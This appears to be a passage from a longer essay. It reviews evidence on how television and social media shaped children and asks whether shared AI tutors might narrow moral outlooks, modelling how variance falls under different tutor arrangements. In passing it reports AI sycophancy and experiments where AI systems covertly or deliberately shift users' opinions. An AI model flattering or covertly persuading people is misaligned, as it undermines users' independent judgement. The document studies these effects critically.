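The effect of television also varied between families. Gentzkow and Shapiro found the most positive effects on verbal skills and general knowledge among children whose families didn't speak English at home, whose mothers hadn't finished high school, or who weren't white. For children with highly educated parents, the effect was smaller and may have been negative. They conclude that the effect depends on what a child would otherwise have been doing. Children who would have heard little English benefited from television, but it may have set back children whose parents would have spent that time reading to them.

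### Berlusconi's channels

Italian children did worse with a different kind of television. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built up Mediaset, a private network that showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport, but no news until 1991. He entered politics only in late 1993. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared similar towns that got the channels at different times, often because hills blocked the signal to some of them.

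A 2017 draft of the paper estimated that a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about 0.85 percentage points in 1994. A similar effect lasted through the 2008 election. The effect was 7.8 points among people who had been under 10 in 1985 and 9.8 points among those who had been 55 or older. There was no significant effect among people whose ages fell in between.

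The young and the old seem to have changed for different reasons. The older viewers got used to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. Those who had been children at the time did not watch the news on his channels significantly more than others. But in tests in 2012, when they were between about 27 and 36, those whose childhood signal had been 1 standard deviation stronger scored lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and about a fifth in literacy. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association.

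A vote for Berlusconi doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, because under Vavova's rule a critic can't use the disputed opinion as proof of bad reasoning. The numeracy scores are a better reason for concern, since people can accept them whatever they think of Berlusconi. The voters' later behaviour also suggests something broader than loyalty to him. In 2013 the extra support went to the Five Star Movement, whose policies were very different from Berlusconi's but whose leader, like him, used simpler language than mainstream politicians.

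The estimates are imprecise, though. The true loss in numeracy could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to half a standard deviation, and the literacy result is only marginally significant. Nearly every town had the channels by 1990, so a few extra years of access would have to account for these losses, which is surprising. The draft cites a Norwegian study that also found lower scores on military entrance tests among people who grew up with entertainment television. If the Italian effect is real, it counts against the idea that late adolescence is the most impressionable age, since people aged 10 to 24 in 1985 showed no such losses.

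### A programme that tried to change attitudes

Unlike the other two television studies, *Casting roles, casting votes* (Duquennois and Zeng, 2024) looked at moral attitudes. It studied *Sesame Street*, the American children's programme that began in November 1969. One of the producers' aims was to make children more tolerant, so they showed black and white adults living as equals on a city street, and women with jobs. Chester Pierce, a psychiatrist who studied the effects of racism, advised them.

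Duquennois and Zeng compared people young enough to watch the show when it began with people a few years older, across counties where different shares of households could receive it. They used about 57,000 responses to election surveys from 2006 to 2020, when these people were between their late thirties and early sixties. A 20-point increase in coverage during the preschool years raised reported votes for minority candidates for the House of Representatives by 13%, and for women by 9.7%. White respondents also showed less bias against black people. The show seems to have had little effect on policy views or party loyalties.

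These effects are large for an hour-a-day programme, and other researchers should check them before anyone relies on the exact figures. The votes are self-reported, and the data show who could receive the programme but not who watched it. Still, of these studies, this one is the most relevant to the concern about deferral, because it suggests that what small children watch can affect whom they treat as an equal forty years later.

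Most people will welcome the direction of this change, but the makers of *Sesame Street* chose it, and a company with a less admirable aim might have been just as successful. The example is therefore encouraging for people who want AI tutors to have a good character, but worrying for people who don't trust the companies to choose that character.

### Facebook arrives at college

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with a large national survey of students' health. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They compare this to a rise in depression from 25% to 27% of students, and to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job.

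The harm was greater among students who might feel left out, such as those who lived off campus. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. More students also said poor mental health had hurt their academic work. But the students were young adults using a very early version of Facebook, and the study followed its effects for at most two and a half years.

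The table brings the four studies together. The effects use different units, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Medium and users | What changed | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US television, before school | Test scores in adolescence | +0.02 SD per year | Gentzkow and Shapiro |
| Italian entertainment television, under 10 in 1985 | Numeracy in adulthood | About −0.25 SD | Durante and colleagues |
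| Italian entertainment television, under 10 in 1985 | Voting for Berlusconi's party | +7.8 points | Durante and colleagues |
| *Sesame Street*, before school | Reported votes for minority candidates | +13% | Duquennois and Zeng |
| Facebook, at college | Poor mental health | +0.085 SD | Braghieri and colleagues |

If these estimates are right, sceptics can't dismiss new fears on the grounds that past ones were all unfounded, because some media did harm young people, although none ruined them. But the alarmists' record is no better, since American television seems to have helped many of the children they worried about.

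### The disputes over violent games and social media

Researchers never agreed on whether violent video games make children aggressive. Some, such as Bushman and Anderson in 2002, studied players' hostile expectations and treated games as a cause of aggression. Elson and Ferguson reviewed 25 years of research in 2014 and argued that the debate had gone astray. Agreement is difficult partly because aggression can mean many things. Someone who expects strangers to be hostile after playing a violent game may never hit anyone. Orben thinks researchers split into camps because they lacked a shared theory.

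South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 to 2021, and China now limits under-18s to three hours of games a week. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the Korean law had no effect and that the Chinese limits did not reduce heavy play. These findings are a reason to doubt that time limits would protect children from AI companions, though they don't show that games are harmless.

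After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* sets out seven lines of evidence that social media harms young people, including testimony from parents, teachers and clinicians. In a 2025 survey it cites, 44% of parents called social media the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. Parents see their children every day, but many parents in 1941 might have blamed radio in the same way. The Facebook study is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Facebook.

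Welsey‐Smith and Fleming (2025), in *Debate*, make a more cautious case for acting now. They think the evidence increasingly points to small but fairly consistent harms, and they argue that these add up because nearly all teenagers use social media. If depression rose by two percentage points, for example, 20,000 more people in every million would be depressed. They therefore want governments to take precautions before scientists settle what causes what.

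The US National Academies concluded that published research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Mansfield and colleagues say the research is inconclusive because most studies only compare how much teenagers use social media with how they feel, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to use it more. Two of the reviews they examined found that the effects were smaller or more similar in better studies. They suggest that Australia's 2024 ban on accounts for under-16s may be based on a misreading of the evidence.

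Randomised trials have not settled the dispute either. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues note in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects, and that reviewers often trust them over more worrying observational studies. Braghieri and colleagues give one reason for caution. If researchers pay one student to leave Facebook, her friends are still on it, so the trial can't show what would happen if nobody had it. A trial that took an AI companion away from one child in a class would have the same problem.

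*Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a recent review of five years of studies, describes dangers such as cyberbullying and sexual extortion, but finds that researchers still can't make strong causal claims. Another recent review, *The youth mental health crisis*, concludes that the long-term link with mental health is likely to be small. As of 2026, there is little doubt that social media harms some young people, but researchers still disagree about whether it has made a whole generation less healthy and how much proof a government needs before it acts.

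### A medium that answers

A chatbot answers a child in a way that none of these media did. Every child who tuned in to a radio drama heard the same story, including a boy who had just hit his sister. A chatbot can tell that boy he was right, ask him for his sister's side, or write his school essay on kindness for him. Social media falls in between, because children do get replies there, but mostly from people who have their own opinions and can take offence and leave.

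We can therefore learn little from television about the effects of sycophancy or of answers on request, which are behind much of the fear about AI. We can also learn little from it about the hoped-for benefits of Socratic tutors, because no television programme could find the contradiction in what a child had just said.

Other lessons apply better to AI. The effect of an AI tutor or companion will probably depend on what it replaces, as it did with American television. The same companion could help a child whom nobody talks to and harm one who would otherwise be out with friends. Its effect will also depend on what a company puts into it, since the same television set could receive *Sesame Street* or soap operas. Any harm may also take a long time to show up. The Italian children took their numeracy tests 27 years after the signal was measured.

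The research methods used for television will be harder to reuse. Researchers who knew where a transmitter stood could work out roughly what nearby children had been able to watch, but two children in the same class can have completely different conversations with the same chatbot. Chatbots also reached much of the world almost at once, so there are few towns that got them late to compare with towns that got them early. School contracts could provide some comparisons. Estonia, for example, began by offering ChatGPT Edu to only two grades. But students in the other grades could use ordinary chatbots at home, so comparing the grades would show only what the school's version added.

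Most research on earlier media also measured mood, aggression or grades, and seldom moral outlook, so it offers limited evidence to either side. A student whom Facebook made miserable might still be an excellent judge of what is fair. If a study found that AI companions leave children as cheerful as before, we still wouldn't know whether those children could take an opponent's argument seriously.

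### What researchers want to do differently for AI

Mansfield and colleagues fear that researchers will repeat with AI the mistakes they made with social media. They cite the UK regulator Ofcom's finding that two in five British children aged 7 to 12, and four in five teenagers, already use generative AI. They want researchers to stop treating a technology as a single force with a single effect. "Time spent with AI" would be as poor a measure as screen time, because it would count an hour of maths hints and an hour of flattery as the same. They also ask for methods that can separate cause from coincidence, and for data on children outside rich countries. Such data matters a great deal for deferral, because most of the adults of 2080 will have grown up in those places.

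Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, are more concerned with how slowly evidence arrives. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, they argue that technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and access to data. Good evidence therefore comes late, governments struggle to regulate without it, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research.

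They propose several ways out:

- public registries where people can report harms, like those for car crashes
- a lower standard of evidence for starting to *test* a remedy, which expert or citizen panels would set
- an even lower standard when a company obstructs research or hides its own safety tests
- independent lists that rank products by their potential for harm, as chemists already have for chemicals

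They would also test remedies while other researchers are still measuring the harm. For AI companions, that would mean trying out a less agreeable version before there is proof that agreeable ones stop children learning fairness. This need not conflict with Mansfield and colleagues' warnings about policies based on weak evidence, because researchers can stop a trial after six months far more easily than a government can reverse a national ban.

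Public registries would be least useful for the kind of harm that matters most to deferral. A mother can report that a chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself, but she is much less likely to report that he has gradually stopped changing his mind when given a good reason, and he may not notice it himself. Researchers would have to test for this change directly, and they could add such tests to studies of children's mood and grades at little extra cost.

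## Whether children who share a few AI tutors will come to share a moral outlook

Even if AI tutors taught every child to reason well, millions of pupils who had learned the same moral outlook from one product would be poor at finding one another's mistakes.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose 11 people vote on whether an argument contains a mistake, and each is right 60% of the time. If they decide independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time, because the result is wrong only when at least six of them are wrong. If they all repeat what one tutor told them, and the tutor is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time. That vote would look more trustworthy because it would be unanimous, even though it would reflect only the tutor's judgment.

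Partial copying lowers the majority's accuracy less. If each voter repeats the tutor's answer 30% of the time and otherwise decides alone, the majority is right about 68% of the time. But on the questions the tutor gets wrong, the majority is right only about 29% of the time.

Separate judgment isn't always better. A tutor that was right 80% of the time would be right more often than the majority of the 11 independent voters, and if each voter were right only 40% of the time, their majority would be right 25% of the time. But nobody can measure how often a tutor is right about the deferred questions. When people who reasoned separately disagree, they at least learn that somebody is wrong.

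People raised without AI also share errors. For example, eleven voters who grew up in one village with one religion do not judge independently. AI tutors would make deliberation worse in this respect only if the children they taught varied less in outlook than children raised in other ways.

### How much variety one tutor could remove

A simple model shows what this depends on. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Give each family a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it favours settling other stars, and give the tutor a score for the outlook its answers convey. Then

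child's outlook = (1 − w) × family's outlook + w × tutor's outlook

where w is the tutor's share of the influence. Take w = 0.3 and a tutor with a score of 6. A child from a family at 2 ends up at 3.2, and a child from a family at 8 ends up at 7.4. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4.2, or 70% of what it was. *Variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, falls to 0.7², or 49% of its former level.

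If each family instead picks a tutor that shares its outlook, the children stay at 2 and 8, so variance does not fall. The table gives the results for these and other arrangements, all with w = 0.3.

| The tutor each child gets | Variance among children, compared with their families |
|---|---|
| The same one as everybody else | 49% |
| A random one, from tutors as varied as the families | 58% |
| One that half matches the family and is half the same for everyone | 72% |
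| One that matches the family | 100% |
| One whose outlook is half as far again from the average as the family's | 132% |

The second row is surprising because even a huge choice of tutors preserves little variety if chance decides who gets which. A devout family may draw a secular tutor, and the two influences then partly cancel. How families are matched with tutors matters much more than the number of tutors. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a formal model of writing style in which a similar choice, between one shared assistant and personalised ones, helps determine whether people converge on a common norm or settle into separate ones.

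If the same thing happened again when the children became parents, a single tutor would reduce variance to 24% after two generations and 12% after three. Real populations would probably stay more varied, because friends, books and luck keep adding differences that the model leaves out.

### Do different AI models give different answers?

If rival tutors give much the same answers, switching companies may make little difference to a family. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and studied 25 of them in detail. They used software to score the similarity of answers from different models to the same request, with 1 meaning identical. The average scores were between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

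*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the similarity. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they score about 0.7 even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Some similarity remains after allowing for this, since pairs of answers from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. In the paper's own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time included a river.

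But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how common the comparison is among people now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but suspected that AI had written most of what they received. When they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. A company could therefore widen the range of a tutor's answers fairly easily by changing its instructions.

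Children who all write in a chatbot's style might still disagree about what is right, because similar wording doesn't always mean similar thinking. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied programs that people submitted to contests on the data science site Kaggle. As AI assistants spread, the wording of the code became more alike, but he found no sign that contestants' approaches to the problems converged.

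The evidence on political and moral opinions is more worrying than that on metaphors. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic requests for help writing about political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models leaned towards the same side of American opinion. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models understate how much cultures disagree about morality, though some of the models it tested were as old as GPT-2.

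### One tutor in several languages

A single tutor may give children different moral advice, because its judgments can change with the language. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tested five models on questions with agreed answers. On one set, they gave the expected answer 86% to 96% of the time in English but 54% to 87% in Vietnamese. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared English and Chinese, and found that changing the language a model reasoned in moved its judgments about twice as much as changing the language of the question.

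This variety doesn't help deliberation, though. A tutor that gave Vietnamese children worse answers would not pass on Vietnamese moral traditions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that their verdicts differed a good deal, but the underlying moral ideas did not become more local. The models generally matched people's judgments best in English, even when the judgments came from Chinese sources. A tutor used worldwide could therefore weaken local traditions and still give inconsistent advice.

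### Do people adopt an AI system's views?

Similar answers would reduce variety only if they changed what people think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 American adults wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue that it is. Afterwards, 45% of this group said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help. Most participants thought the assistant's suggestions were balanced.

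*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In the first, biased suggestions moved people's views by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warning people about the bias didn't help.

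The experiments that Dolan describes don't show whether the change lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured persuasion over a longer period in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Immediately after a conversation with an AI system trying to persuade them, people's agreement with a political statement was 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than after a neutral chat. Five to ten months later, the difference was 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

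These figures suggest that one conversation leaves w far below 0.3. If someone started at 50 and the AI argued for 100, a lasting shift of 1.9 points would close about 4% of the gap, so w would be about 0.04. A tutor that everyone shared would then leave 92% of the variance. But children may have thousands of conversations with a tutor. If each of nine conversations permanently closed 4% of the remaining gap, w would reach about 0.3. Nobody knows whether effects accumulate like this, and a child's family would also keep influencing her.

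Changes in moral judgments may last longer than changes in political ones, but the evidence is weak. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how wrong certain acts were and then discuss them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above 5 out of 9, and for strictness on acts rated below 5. People's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the change was still present two weeks later.

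Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate the same thing again, which would look the same as persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out, but the scenarios in the control group had an average rating close to the midpoint, so they are a poor comparison. A better experiment would have chosen at random which way the chatbot tried to move people's ratings.

In all these studies, researchers had told the AI to favour a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested an AI more like a Socratic tutor. They asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as conflicts between a career and a relationship. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a choice or promote any values. These participants then favoured personal goals over duties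 and other people more than did those who only read a fixed AI-written text. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

The three products moved people in the same direction, which again suggests that rival tutors might have similar effects. But Rahman and colleagues did not detect participants' values or advice becoming more alike. These findings are consistent, because if everyone moves one point in the same direction, the average changes without the spread changing. For variety to fall, people who start far from the tutor's outlook must move further than people who start near it.

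AI tutors could also spread a habit rather than an opinion. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that reflection with an AI guide made participants more willing to admit that they might be wrong, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and that the effect was just as large 14 days later. If a generation learned this habit from one tutor, its members would be alike in a way that should help them deliberate.

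These experiments provide little evidence about children. Jakesch and colleagues accepted nobody under 18, Rahman and colleagues and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also studied adults, and the participants in Teng's experiment were 23 on average. The Chinese textbook reform is a closer comparison because students read the new books while still at school, but a textbook can't respond to a student as an AI tutor can.

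### Families that use AI to keep the world out

Buck Shlegeris fears the opposite outcome, in which AI lets parents isolate their children from beliefs other than the family's own. Today this takes enormous effort, because parents have to check books and websites, find a suitable curriculum and live near families who agree with them. Their children may later struggle to find work because they know little about the wider world, and many of them leave.

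Shlegeris thinks AI could remove each of these obstacles. It could write thousands of exciting novels that fit the family's beliefs, teach mathematics well without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends. If AI also did most of the work in the economy, a sheltered upbringing would no longer hurt the child's career prospects. If people stopped dying of old age, the elders who made the rules might enforce them for centuries.

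He also expects parents to have better reasons to isolate their children. AI could produce media that are extremely good at capturing attention, and make it easy to study each person and learn how to manipulate them. A careful parent might be right to keep a child away from much of this, but could end up shielding the child from honest disagreement too.

Some of Shlegeris's friends reply that people who thought about it carefully would choose to expose their beliefs to criticism, but he doubts that most people want this. If an AI system told a devout man that his faith was mistaken, he would probably switch to one that agreed with him.

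Shlegeris acknowledges that this is speculation, and isolating a child may be harder than he suggests. Many children already get around the age limits on chatbots, and one friend with an ordinary phone could expose a child to many outside views. But parents can do damage without isolating a child completely, because a girl who hears other views only after years of lessons on why outsiders lie may dismiss everything they tell her.

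### What each outcome would do to deliberation

If most people learned their moral outlook from one tutor, they would agree easily. That would undermine one of Ord's safeguards, which is to require a large supermajority for choices that close off others. When people got their opinion from the same place, their agreement is little evidence that they are right, and an error in the tutor's outlook could go uncorrected in every vote.

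Sealed communities would preserve many outlooks, and Hanson might welcome them as a source of the cultural variety he thinks humanity is losing. But a thousand people who all repeat their community's creed add no more information to a vote than one of them would. They would also be unlikely to change their minds when outsiders found a mistake in it. Deliberation needs people who start with different views and can be persuaded by one another's reasons, and sealing communities would preserve only the difference in views.

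Sealed communities would be less dangerous in one respect than a generation that shared a moral outlook. As long as they could block a permanent decision, humanity would probably stay undecided, and a later generation could try again. A generation that agreed on the wrong answer might act on it at once. However, sealed communities might also fail to agree on stopping an urgent threat, or the largest might impose its creed on the rest.

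Both outcomes could happen together. Most families might accept whatever tutor the school provides, while a determined minority uses AI to keep their children apart. The reflecting population would then contain a large group with shared blind spots and several small groups that wouldn't listen to the large one.

### What decides between them

The number of suppliers matters more for voting than in the variance model. Suppose people are split into equal groups, each group copies a different tutor, and each tutor is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 65% of the time with three tutors and 68% with five, and with 11 it reaches the 75% that independent voters achieve. These gains require the tutors to make their mistakes independently, which seems doubtful because *IssueBench* found rival models leaning the same way. Tutors from five companies could easily be worth fewer than five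 independent ones.

Suppliers could also influence deliberation on purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could decide which positions it argues for. National school contracts would increase that power.

Personalisation works against a shared outlook, because a tutor that adapts to each child's opinions would preserve variety. Sycophancy makes chatbots bad advisers after a quarrel, but it could also preserve variety without anyone planning it. But personalisation may change a system's influence less than expected. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked AI for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. The study was short and didn't measure whether people's moral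 views converged.

How much control parents have over a personalised tutor determines whose opinions it matches. A tutor that matches the parents' opinions can keep a child in their creed. If it matches the child's opinions instead, she may drift away from her parents, but towards whatever she already thought. Schools or governments could instead require every tutor to explain serious alternatives and leave the rest to the family. That resembles the third row of the table, where variance falls to 72%. Some loss of variety may be acceptable if children can understand people from other families.

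Such a rule would need limits, because whoever decided which alternatives were serious would influence every child. Requiring tutors to answer children's questions about other views accurately would be safer than prescribing a list of views for every tutor to teach.

### Measuring the spread

Researchers could find out by asking successive cohorts of 18-year-olds the same moral questions, along with which AI tutors they had used and how their parents had configured those tutors. The parents should answer the moral questions too. A survey in 2027 would provide a baseline, since its respondents were already about 13 when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

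The two fears imply different results. If a shared tutor is making children alike, children whose families differ by a given amount should differ less from each other than such children did in earlier cohorts, and the overall spread of moral outlooks should shrink. If parents are using AI to pass on their creed, children should resemble their parents more closely than before, and the spread should stay the same or grow. If companies have taught different outlooks, children who use different tutors should differ even when their parents agree.

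A fall in variance to 49% would be easy to detect. If answers follow a bell curve, about 60 people in each cohort would give an 80% chance of finding it. Detecting a fall to 92% with the same chance would take about 4,500 in each. Lotteries would help here too, because families otherwise choose tutors that suit them.

Less disagreement would not always be bad. Few people would want to revive the old dispute over interracial marriage, for example. Surveys should therefore measure both respondents' opinions and their openness to good arguments.

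An update to a popular tutor would provide a clearer test. Suppose a company changed how its tutor talked about eating meat, without any new argument or discovery to prompt the change. If the opinions of the next pupils shifted in the same direction and those of children using other tutors did not, the pupils would be taking their answers from the company.
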